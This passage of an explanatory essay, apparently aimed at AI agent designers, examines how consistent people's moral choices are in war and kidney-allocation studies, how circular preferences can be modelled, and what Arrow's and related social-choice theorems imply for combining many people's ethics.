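| Scenario | Spare the most civilians | Compromise | Save the most soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |
| 2 | 4 civilians, 0 soldiers | 2 civilians, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 6 soldiers |

Suppose a participant spares the 2 million civilians in scenario 1 and saves the 6 million soldiers in scenario 2. These choices contradict each other, assuming only that saving more lives is better. The first implies that sparing 2 million civilians is at least as good as saving 7 million soldiers, and so better than saving 6 million. The second implies that saving 6 million soldiers is at least as good as saving 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, and so better than sparing the 2 million civilians alone.

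The participant contradicted themselves by refusing to sacrifice civilians when each civilian death would have saved 3.5 soldiers, then agreeing to it when each death saved only 1.5.

Participants went through the 21 scenarios under two of three conditions: neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, the civilians supported it, or the soldiers had volunteered. Depending on the condition, 71% to 78% of participants had no consistency violations. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. Simulated participants who reacted to the numbers as real ones did on average, but made each choice independently, had a median of 45.

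Some people passed the test without having to weigh civilians against soldiers. Someone who always refuses to bomb civilians can't violate the axiom, and 367 participants made the same extreme choice in every scenario. But among those who chose at least one compromise, 58% to 64% also had no violations. A simple habit could explain some of these cases. A participant who always took the halfway option would pass, apart from rounding, because that option maximises civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved. Habit can't explain all of the results, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. The test can also miss mistakes. When the researchers changed one answer at random for each perfectly consistent participant, 39% still had no violations in the condition where nobody had wanted the war.

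People could pass while taking the circumstances into account. Most participants (78%) answered differently in their two conditions, generally in a sensible direction. For example, they tended to sacrifice fewer civilians when the civilians had opposed the war than when the civilians had supported it.

### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues concluded that people have an intuitive system that weighs competing values and picks the option that feels most right. They presented this as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm about harming people and deliberate reasoning about consequences. Cushman and Greene had suggested that the alarm makes absolute demands that can't be traded against anything else. If so, people should always choose one extreme or the other, but 71% of participants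 chose a compromise in at least one condition.

Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues objected that the theory must also explain why people's compromises are consistent with each other, and that no version of it contains a mechanism for this. In a commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene maintained that studies of brain damage still point to separate emotional and rational processes, but accepted that the theory "needs revision".

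Guzmán and colleagues also ruled out conscious reasoning, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between options to avoid contradictions. This conclusion seems too strong, since someone following the halfway rule doesn't have to keep track of any. More generally, a person whose choices satisfy the axiom behaves as if maximising something, but several mental processes could produce that behaviour.

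A designer can use the result without settling the dispute, because it shows that one person's answers in one sitting can fit together well. But Guzmán and colleagues also propose that the mind constructs a weighting of values for each situation and discards it afterwards. If they are right, a person who answers consistently in one sitting may still have different priorities in the next.

### Reconciling the two results

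None of these studies gave both tests to the same people, so any explanation of the difference has to come from comparing them.

| Study | What varied | Time between questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War scenarios (Guzmán and colleagues) | Two quantities | One session of about 15 minutes | 71–78% had no contradictions |
| Kidney patients (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, second study) | Five features | Up to two weeks | 86–88% stability on contested cases, 99% on easy ones |
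| Kidney patients (Keswani and colleagues) | Eight features | Up to two weeks | 6–20% departures from the usual answer |
| Sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | Nothing but the names | 6–8 days | 8–20% reversals |

The number of features that differ seems to matter less than whether they conflict. In the second kidney study, the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features, as they did in the contested ones, yet people's choices were 99% stable. Keswani and colleagues separated the two factors more clearly. In some of their comparisons, all eight features differed but seven favoured the same patient. In others, only four differed, two favouring each patient. People's choices were more stable in the first kind.

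When considerations conflict, the options are closer in value, so a small influence can change the decision. In both kidney studies, people changed their answers more often when their estimated scores for the two patients were closer together. Keswani and colleagues estimated those scores from other comparisons, so the link isn't a result of using the same answers twice. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers.

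Time seems to have a smaller effect, at least over two weeks. Model stability declined only slightly as the gap between sessions grew. The war study could not have detected a change in priorities over days, because participants finished in about 15 minutes.

The answer format probably matters too. In the war study, a participant whose priorities shifted slightly could move to a neighbouring compromise, often without contradicting an earlier answer. Someone choosing between two kidney patients has no intermediate option, so the same small shift either has no effect or reverses the decision.

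### Noise, fatigue or a change of mind

Carelessness explains little of the instability. In the second kidney study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which looks more like hesitation than inattention. On the comparison that split people 53 to 47, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

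Most changes also don't seem to come from people thinking again and reaching a new conclusion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a real change of mind should last, so they invited their participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it in the third, compared with people who hadn't. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. This evidence is only suggestive, because people can't always tell why their judgments changed.

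Fatigue is harder to separate from learning. Keswani and colleagues split their participants into four groups, dividing them at the median on response stability and on model stability. The two groups with stable responses, 196 people, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and concentrated on what mattered most to them, or they may have started without a settled view and formed one by making choices. A designer would want to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from learning, but both explanations predict the same answers.

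The people with unstable responses fell into two groups. For 55 of them, the fitted models stayed fairly similar and used many features in every session, which suggests that their priorities were fixed even though their answers varied. The other 153 are the ones whose models became less accurate over time. The importance they gave to different features changed a lot, and they answered faster than the 55. They may have been choosing partly at random, judging each case separately, or still working out what they thought.

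The researchers asked people who completed all five sessions to describe how they had decided, but only at the end of the last session. By then it was too late to find out why someone had chosen one patient in the first week and the other in the second.

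## How can one person's inconsistent choices become one policy, and should they?

A designer who can't find out why someone's answers conflict still needs a policy for the agent. A person can apply one simple rule perfectly and still end up with circular preferences, so the conflict may not come from carelessness or a change of mind.

### A rule that runs in a circle

Suppose a user, Nora, always picks the patient who is better on more features. She is choosing between patients A, B and C from the earlier kidney example. A would gain 25 years of life, has waited one year and has one dependant. B would gain 15 years, has waited seven and has no dependants. C would gain five years, has waited four and has three dependants.

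| Comparison | More years gained | Longer wait | More dependants | Nora's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

Nora prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her rule produces a cycle because it ignores the size of each difference. A's 20 extra years of life over C count for as much as C's three extra years of waiting.

Psychologists call this rule tallying. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients used a version of it for hard decisions. One interviewee gave three points to one patient, for dependants, years of life and normal weight, and two to the other, for working hours and waiting time.

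In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) reported cycles of this kind. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each beat one of the others on two of these qualities. Seventeen students had circular preferences, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that would result from choosing the partner who was better on more qualities. May concluded that in many economic situations, a theory that gives each option a single value can't even approximate people's preferences.

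### Fitting scores to a circle

Nora's rule gives the same answer every time, but real answers vary. Suppose that she answers each question ten times, and chooses A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times and C over A 6 times. A designer would usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. If β, the reliability of her answers, is set to 1, the formula given earlier can be written as

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

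Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, explain that this formula, when applied to one person, assumes the person has a fixed value for each option. Each time they choose, a random error from something like mood, limited attention or misreading the question shifts that value. They pick whichever option then comes out higher, so the model attributes every inconsistency to error.

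Fitting the model means finding the scores that make Nora's answers most likely. Because she compared every pair equally often, these are the scores that make each patient's expected number of wins equal the actual number. A won 12 of its 20 comparisons (8 against B and 4 against C). B won 9, and so did C. B and C therefore get the same score, which the designer can set to 0 because only differences between scores matter. A has to win 60% of the time against each of them:

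e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + 1) = 0.6, so s_A = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

| Comparison | Nora's answers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The model turns Nora's clear preference for B over C into a tie, and it reverses her preference for C over A. An agent that follows the scores would give the kidney to A even if only A and C were waiting.

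The fit depends only on each option's total wins, so people who make very different choices can get the same scores. Someone who chose A over B 6 times, B over C 5 times and C over A 4 times would also give A 12 wins and B and C 9 each. That person mildly favours A and has no cycle, but their scores would be the same as Nora's.

If Nora's answers followed these scores, a mismatch this large would occur only about one time in 40, so the model probably doesn't describe her. But her preferences may not be stably circular either. A ranking without cycles can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so if she had such a ranking in each of the ten sessions, at most 20 of her 30 answers would follow the circle. Because 21 did, at least one session must have contained a full cycle. In the other nine, each session's answers could have fit a consistent ranking, with the ranking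 changing between sessions.

### Measuring the circle

A designer can at least measure how much of the data a ranking leaves out. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) present HodgeRank, a method that splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

For Nora, the calculation starts with how far each answer is from an even split: 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. If each number were the difference between two options' scores, the three would add up to zero, as the climbs and descents do on a circular walk. They add up to 0.6. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives each a circular part of 0.2, and what remains after subtracting it fits a ranking.

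| Comparison | Distance from an even split | Rankable part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The squares of the original numbers add up to 0.14, and those of the circular part to 0.12, so the circular part accounts for 86% of the total. The rankable part puts A above B and C, which tie. It gives the same predictions as the Bradley-Terry model (60%, 50% and 40%), but the designer now knows that this ranking captures only 14% of the pattern in Nora's answers. Jiang and colleagues call such a check a "certificate of reliability".

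The exact result depends on how the designer measures preference. If the designer uses the logarithm of the odds, another option they describe, the circular share is 83% and C scores slightly higher than B.

With more patients, it also matters where the cycles are. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Their ranking is reliable only between the groups. If a user's cycles all involve patients with similar claims, an agent could follow the ranking between groups of similar patients and use another method within each group. Cycles that connect patients far apart in the ranking would be a reason not to use it at all. If the user hasn't compared every pair, the designer also has to look for cycles longer than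 three, because a cycle of six patients can exist without any cycle of three.

Another possibility is to keep the circular part of the preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a preference model for training language models. The preference model predicts each choice from a difference in scores plus a second term that can represent circular preferences. On a standard test of such models, this improved accuracy only slightly, by 1.23% with one small language model, and the test was not about ethics.

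An agent can't follow a circular preference directly, so Huang and colleagues train theirs towards a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head comparison. In Nora's case, this policy is a lottery that gives the kidney to A with probability 1/3, to B with probability 1/6 and to C with probability 1/2. C has the best chance because it loses only to B, and B loses so heavily to A that the lottery seldom picks it. The Bradley-Terry model ranks C joint last from the same 30 answers.

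### Models closer to human reasoning

A single score per patient may also misrepresent how people decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* includes a simulated chooser who gives the kidney to the patient with more dependants. If the patients are equal on that, the chooser compares their history of drinking, then their criminal history, and finally the years of life they would gain. This rule is lexicographic, meaning that it uses each feature only to break ties on the more important ones.

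A strict lexicographic rule can't produce a cycle, but it allows no trade-offs. If it ranks dependants first, one extra dependant outweighs any number of years of life. Several of the kidney interviewees were more flexible. One compared years of life first and considered dependants only when the years were close.

That flexibility makes cycles possible again. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years if the difference is more than five years, and otherwise the one who has waited longer. F would gain 10 years and has waited six, G would gain 14 and has waited four, and H would gain 18 and has waited two. The person chooses F over G and G over H based on waiting time, but H over F because H would gain eight more years.

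Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that some people do have circular preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of them had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. They tended to choose the larger prize when the odds were similar, and the better odds when the difference was large. When Tversky explained cycle-free preferences to the students, they were almost certain that their own choices had no cycles. Because he selected people who were likely to show the pattern, the experiment does not measure how common it is.

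Ignoring small differences is reasonable when the information is uncertain. Tversky's example is an employer who disregards small gaps in IQ scores because the tests are imprecise. Forecasts of a patient's remaining years are surely imprecise too. A designer could avoid the cycles by sorting patients into fixed bands, such as 10 to 14 years and 15 to 19. But then a patient with 15 years left would be chosen over one with 14, however long each had waited.

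Researchers have compared how well different models predict people's choices. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used data from two earlier studies in which people chose between kidney patients. Their two-stage model first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then adds up the results. The table shows the percentage of new choices that each type of model predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

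| Model, fitted to each person separately | Life jackets, 673 people | Kidneys, 15 people | Kidneys, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | 62% | not tested | not tested |
| Decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) | 64% | 83% | 79% |
| Weighted sum of features | 64% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 65% | 89% | 86% |
| Two-stage model | not tested | 90% | 90% |

The lexicographic rule did nearly as well as the others on the life jacket questions, but none of them did well. Mohsin and colleagues suspect that 30 comparisons per person were too few. On the kidney questions, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than a weighted sum. Models may have little room to improve on 90% accuracy, since people often depart from their own usual answers on contested cases.

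A model that accurately predicts answers to similar questions may still fail on different ones. Cousins and colleagues found that a patient's first dependant mattered much more than the second to one participant, and that years of life mattered to this person only when a patient had no dependants. A weighted sum missed both patterns. It counts each additional dependant equally, so it might go badly wrong on a patient with five. The two-stage model captures thresholds, but the version that Cousins and colleagues fitted still gives each patient a single score, so it could not reproduce Nora's cycle.

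Because different value systems can fit the same choices, a designer could show people the fitted rule and ask if they accept it. Asking people to state their own priorities may not work as well. In the life jacket study, participants rated the importance of each feature, but a lexicographic rule based on those ratings matched only 65% of their choices. The best lexicographic rule for each person matched about 80%.

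### Which answer to follow when answers change

Even with a better model, someone must still decide which answers to fit it to. Suppose one user chooses A over B in five sessions and then B over A in the next five, while another user alternates. Averaging treats both users as undecided. Following the latest answer makes sense for the first user, if they have thought it over, but is close to arbitrary for the second.

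In their study of repeated kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues discuss giving more weight to recent answers when people have changed their minds, and using methods designed for noisy data when people make random slips. But the designer has to know which kind of person is answering, and choices alone don't show this. The problem is most serious for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. Their individually fitted models made errors 16 percentage points more often than those of participants who were stable in both respects.

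Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random error. If a user has a steady 70% chance of choosing A, the majority of three answers will favour A about 78% of the time, and the majority of five about 84%. But if Nora's percentages are accurate, asking her more often will only make it clearer that her preferences are circular.

Another approach is to show people the conflict and let them resolve it. Keswani and colleagues suggest this for people who seem to have settled priorities but give different answers to the same question. Explaining a choice can also lead people to reconsider it. Four of the 20 kidney interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation, including one who had said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter but then treated them as a sign of quality of life.

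However, the way a designer presents the conflict can influence how the user resolves it. If the software tells Nora that she prefers A to B and B to C, and asks whether she wants to reconsider C over A, it invites her to put A first. Asking her to reconsider one of the other two choices would favour B or C. It would be fairer to show all three choices together and let her decide which one to change.

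The agent could also leave the decision to a person. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight, and several thought a human should always make the final decision. An agent could defer only in close cases, for example when its model gives each patient a 45% to 55% chance of being chosen. Letting people say they are undecided, as *Indecision Modeling* did with its coin flip, could help identify these cases. But close cases are also where people are least consistent, so the human decision may be just as unstable as the agent's. The main advantage of a hospital committee is that its members can discuss the patients, ask for more information and take responsibility for the result.

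### The money pump

So far we have assumed that a policy should be more consistent than the person it comes from. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes presented in an early form in 1955. It is meant to show that anyone with circular preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

Suppose that an agent shares Nora's preferences and has provisionally assigned a kidney to C. It prefers B to C, so it orders another round of medical tests to switch to B. It then orders a second round to switch to A, because it prefers A to B, and a third to switch back to C, because it prefers C to A. The kidney is now assigned to the same patient as before, but the hospital has paid for three rounds of tests, the organ has spent hours on ice, and the agent's preferences still give it a reason to repeat the cycle.

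Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who can see the whole series of trades coming has a good reason to refuse. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2000 with an example in which foresight doesn't help. The person reasons backwards from the last possible offer, acts on their current preferences at each step, and still ends up paying. Edward McClennen had instead proposed in 1990 that the person adopt a plan and stick to it even when they later prefer to depart from it.

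An agent's designers can build in such a plan, for example by prohibiting the agent from reassigning a kidney unless the medical facts change. This stops the pump without removing the cycle, so the argument supports consistent behaviour over time but does not prove that the agent needs a ranking.

But the cycle still causes a problem if the agent compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C, who gets the kidney. If it starts with B and C, A gets the kidney, and if it starts with C and A, B does. Whoever sets the order therefore decides who gets the kidney. The patients who lose would have a legitimate complaint, even if nobody lost money. This seems to be a better reason for consistency in a public policy than the money pump, because patients with the same claims should not get different results due to an arbitrary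 detail of the procedure.

### When neither option is better

Consistency of this kind does not require the agent to rank every pair of patients. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose Nora can't choose between A and B. If she considered them exactly equal, she should prefer to B a patient who is identical to A but would gain 26 years instead of 25. If she still can't choose between this patient and B, she did not think A and B were equal.

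Ruth Chang agreed in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are not equal, but argued that people can still compare them. She used the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. If that painter improved in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, it seems unlikely that any one step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concluded that the two artists are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics reply that small steps can add up to a large change, or that "more creative" is too vague to give a definite answer.

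On either view, a designer shouldn't treat indecision as a tie. In a Bradley-Terry model, two patients who each have a 50% chance of being chosen have equal scores, so the smallest improvement in one of them would decide the choice. Leaving the pair unranked is more accurate, but an agent that chooses freely between patients it can't rank could end up with one it ranks lower than a patient it passed over. For example, if A+ is identical to A but would gain 26 years, the agent could switch from A+ to B and then from B to A, although it ranks A below A+. To prevent this, the agent can keep a record of the patients it has passed over and refuse to settle on anyone it ranks below one of them. Where the agent has no ranking, a lottery or a committee can decide.

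### Conflicting duties

W. D. Ross gave a different reason to doubt that a formula could represent someone's values. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and not harming others, with no general ranking among them. When duties conflict, a person has to judge which matters more in that case. This view implies that the weights of duties can vary from case to case, but not that preferences are circular. One person interviewed about kidney allocation gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in their other features.

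If Ross was right, a designer can still train a model to predict someone's judgments. But the person hasn't accepted any formula that would justify extending those judgments to unfamiliar cases, so the agent should refer such cases to a human. Someone who thinks the weights are fixed, but that people can't state them, would trust the model in more of these cases.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicting obligations with conflicting beliefs. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false no longer has any reason to hold it, but someone who has to break one obligation to meet another may still owe something to the person they let down, and may reasonably feel regret. If B has waited seven years and loses the kidney to A, B still has a claim, which the hospital's policy could recognise by giving B extra priority for the next suitable organ.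 Because that policy would depend on past decisions as well as on the features of the current patients, its choices might appear inconsistent when modelled one comparison at a time.

### Whether "better than" can be circular

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels went further and argued that circular preferences can be correct. Their best-known examples involve a series of small steps. Two years of torture seems better than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, which in turn seems better than an even milder pain that lasts longer still. The series ends with a mild ache that lasts an enormously long time. Each experience seems better than the next, yet most people would choose the ache over the torture.

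Temkin's explanation, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), is that different factors matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, duration matters most, but when one is agony and the other is trivial, intensity does. Tversky's students followed a very similar rule, which could mean that they were responding to something real about value, or that the philosophical examples rely on a mental shortcut.

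John Broome maintained in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that "better than" can't be circular, just as "taller than" can't, because of how comparisons work. He also distrusted intuitions about very large numbers because people are bad at imagining them. His view explains why the last step of the argument is suspicious, but the examples remain troubling because each judgment is so plausible on its own.

The dispute affects how a designer should interpret cycles in someone's answers. If Broome was right, a settled cycle shows that at least one of the judgments is mistaken, though not which one. If Temkin and Rachels are right, the cycle may accurately reflect the person's values, and giving each patient a score would be wrong in principle. The policy would instead have to specify a choice for every possible group of patients. It might choose C when only A and C are waiting but A when B joins the list,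 which would be hard to explain to C.

### Revising choices and principles together

Philosophers usually treat a person's first answers as open to revision. In 1955, Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of reasoning by adjusting the rules and their judgments about particular inferences until they fit together. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. A person starts with their considered judgments, which exclude any they made hesitantly or while upset. They then look for principles that explain these judgments, and when the two conflict, they may revise either.

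Nora could start by asking why her preferences are circular. She may realise that her rule of counting features treats 20 years of life as no more important than three years of waiting, and reject it. Suppose she then adopts the earlier value system that gives one point for each year gained and each year waited. It ranks A first and C last, so she must give up her preference for C over A. That may be acceptable, since she chose C only six times out of ten.

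But she might feel that this ignores C's three children. If she adds ten points per dependant, C gets 39 points, A 36 and B 22. She can now keep her preference for C over A, but has to give up her preference for B over C. Both systems are consistent and match two of her three original preferences, yet they give the kidney to different patients.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that this method may only rearrange a person's prejudices, since wrong judgments don't become right by fitting together. The same year, Norman Daniels defended a wider version in which people also test their principles against rival moral theories and relevant facts. Nora might learn how long patients usually survive on dialysis, or consider the argument that favouring parents is unfair to people who couldn't have children. This can help her discover her prejudices, but it doesn't guarantee that she will, or that two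 careful people will reach the same conclusion.

For a designer, this means treating the fitted model as a draft. The software can point out a cycle, list the changes that would remove it, and show how each would affect other patients. Nora can then revise a choice, revise a principle or leave the question open, and the software can record her reasons. This takes much longer than answering 60 quick comparisons, and she may want to revise the policy again after seeing its results. But the agent would then follow a policy she has examined, whereas the Bradley-Terry model reversed one of her preferences without her agreement.

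## What do the theorems of social choice rule out when many people's ethics are combined?

Suppose three users of a kidney programme each judge patients by one feature. Iris looks only at the years of life a patient would gain, Omar only at time on the waiting list, and Dana only at dependants.

| User | What counts | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | Years gained (A 25, B 15, C 5) | A, B, C |
| Omar | Years waited (B 7, C 4, A 1) | B, C, A |
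| Dana | Dependants (C 3, A 1, B 0) | C, A, B |

Each of them is consistent. But Iris and Dana prefer A to B, Iris and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Dana prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. Whichever patient gets the kidney, two of the three users would have preferred to give it to the same other patient. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Nora's preferences ran in the same circle, but she could reconsider her rule. Here nobody has made a mistake, and asking more questions would only confirm the three rankings.

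This problem can arise only when there are at least three patients to choose between. *Logic and Social Choice Theory* (Endriss, 2011) proves Kenneth May's 1952 result that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets one extra supporter break a tie.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had studied one voting method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method at all could have a few properties that seem hard to object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

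- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any consistent rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C.

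Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar impossibility theorem applies to methods that choose only a winner instead of a full ranking.

Endriss's proof is about decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one patient above another whenever all the group's members do. Unanimity makes the three users together decisive. The proof then uses the other conditions to show that a smaller group is also decisive.

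Suppose Iris and Omar are decisive together, and everyone has the rankings in the table. Both prefer B to C, so B goes above C in the combined ranking. If A also goes above C, Iris has prevailed over both of the others on that pair. By independence, she will prevail whenever the three of them split that way over A and C, wherever they put B. If A does not go above C, it must go below B, and then Omar has prevailed over both of the others in ranking B above A.

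A person who can decide one pair can decide every pair. Suppose Iris prevails on A over C, and she ranks A and C with two more patients, X and Y, in the order X, A, C, Y. Everyone else also puts X above A and C above Y, but prefers C to A. The combined ranking must put X above A and C above Y by unanimity, and A above C because Iris prevails on that pair, so it must put X above Y. This holds however the others rank X against Y, so by independence Iris decides that pair too. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs, which makes her a dictator. In a population of millions, the same steps narrow a decisive group to one person.

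The conditions conflict because independence requires the method to rank each pair of options separately, while social ordering requires those results to form one consistent ranking. Copying one person's ranking guarantees this consistency.

### What each way out costs

One response is to give up unrestricted domain. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if people's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces a ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that person's favourite. For example, a policy might ignore waiting time, use it to break ties or weigh it heavily. Someone who wants it weighed heavily will probably prefer using it to break ties over ignoring it.

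The three kidney users don't fit this pattern. When three options lie on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, but Omar ranks A last, Dana ranks B last and Iris ranks C last, so none of the options can be the middle one. Ethical disagreements will often be like theirs, because people care about different things instead of wanting more or less of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to single-peakedness, but a designer can't rely on this.

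A designer could instead relax the requirement of a full ranking. Suppose strict preferences still have to be transitive, so that ranking A above B and B above C means ranking A above C, but ties don't. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the other conditions then lead to an oligarchy. The group prefers one option to another if all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can veto a group preference. If Iris, Omar and Dana all have a veto, then A, B and C tie, and a lottery could choose among them.

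A lottery is reasonable here. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different users. A method that uses only rankings, and treats all users alike and all patients alike, therefore cannot favour any patient. But giving every user a veto would be a bad general policy, because in a large population a single objector could force a tie between two patients even if everyone else agreed.

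Most voting rules in use give up independence. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 rank the patients as Iris does, 35 as Omar does and 25 as Dana does. Majority preferences still form a cycle: 65 people prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C and 60 prefer C to A. With these rankings, three familiar procedures each choose a different patient.

| Procedure | Result | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first places wins | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
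| Borda count: add up how often people prefer a patient to each of the others | A 105, B 110, C 85 | B |
| Knockout: A against B, then the winner against C | A beats B 65–35, C beats A 60–40 | C |

The Borda count always gives a ranking, but how it ranks two options can depend on where people place a third. If the 35 people like Omar moved C from second place to last, A would score 140 and B would still score 110. A would win, although nobody had changed their mind about whether A or B is better.

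It is debatable whether that is a defect. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued that a third option can be relevant in the ordinary sense: in the 2000 US presidential election, how voters ranked Ralph Nader was relevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Similarly, putting C between B and A may mean that someone thinks B is much better than A. But it may only reflect who happened to need a kidney that week. A drawback of the Borda count is that whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over the result.

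Arrow's framework also excludes any information beyond rankings. If people grade the patients in a shared vocabulary, the group can rank them by their median grades:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | excellent | acceptable | poor |
| Omar | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Dana | good | poor | excellent |
| Median | good | acceptable | acceptable |

A wins, even though Omar and Dana both prefer C to A. With an odd number of people, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, rewritten for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed it into a full theory of voting. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But the method relies on "good" meaning roughly the same thing to everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people's standards for awarding grades can differ widely, the grades carry no more information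 than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

### Strategic answers

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that people sometimes have a reason not to. If a rule picks a single winner from three or more options, and every option can win, then somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

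In the example with 100 people, B wins the Borda count by five points. If ten of the 40 people who share Iris's ranking pretend to rank the patients A, C, B, the scores become 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C, so A, their favourite, wins. If all 40 do this, C, their least favourite, wins with 125 points.

People who compare invented patients for a study don't know which real patients will come up or how others have answered, so it is difficult for them to manipulate the result precisely. But they can easily do it crudely. For example, someone who wants parents to get more priority can answer as if nothing else mattered.

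Single-peaked preferences help here as well, because choosing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one person's ranking at random also removes the incentive, but someone with eccentric views may then decide the outcome. Researchers have looked for voting rules that make a successful lie too hard to compute, but according to Endriss, more recent work suggests that this difficulty isn't an effective protection against lying.

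### Private matters

Some choices are nobody else's business, such as whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly (Sen, 1970). Sen's paper, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considers a minimal protection for such choices. At least two people must each have one pair of options, differing only in something private to them, where the option they like less cannot win. The paper proves that no rule for combining preferences can guarantee even this for every possible set of preferences while also respecting unanimity.

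Suppose a shared AI assistant can show a graphic war photograph to Paul, to Lena, or to neither. Paul thinks it is wrong to look at such pictures, but if one of them has to, he would rather it were him, because he thinks it would harm Lena more. Lena thinks people have a duty to face what war does, and that Paul needs the lesson more than she does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Neither sees it | Only Paul sees it | Only Lena sees it |
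| Lena | Only Paul sees it | Only Lena sees it | Neither sees it |

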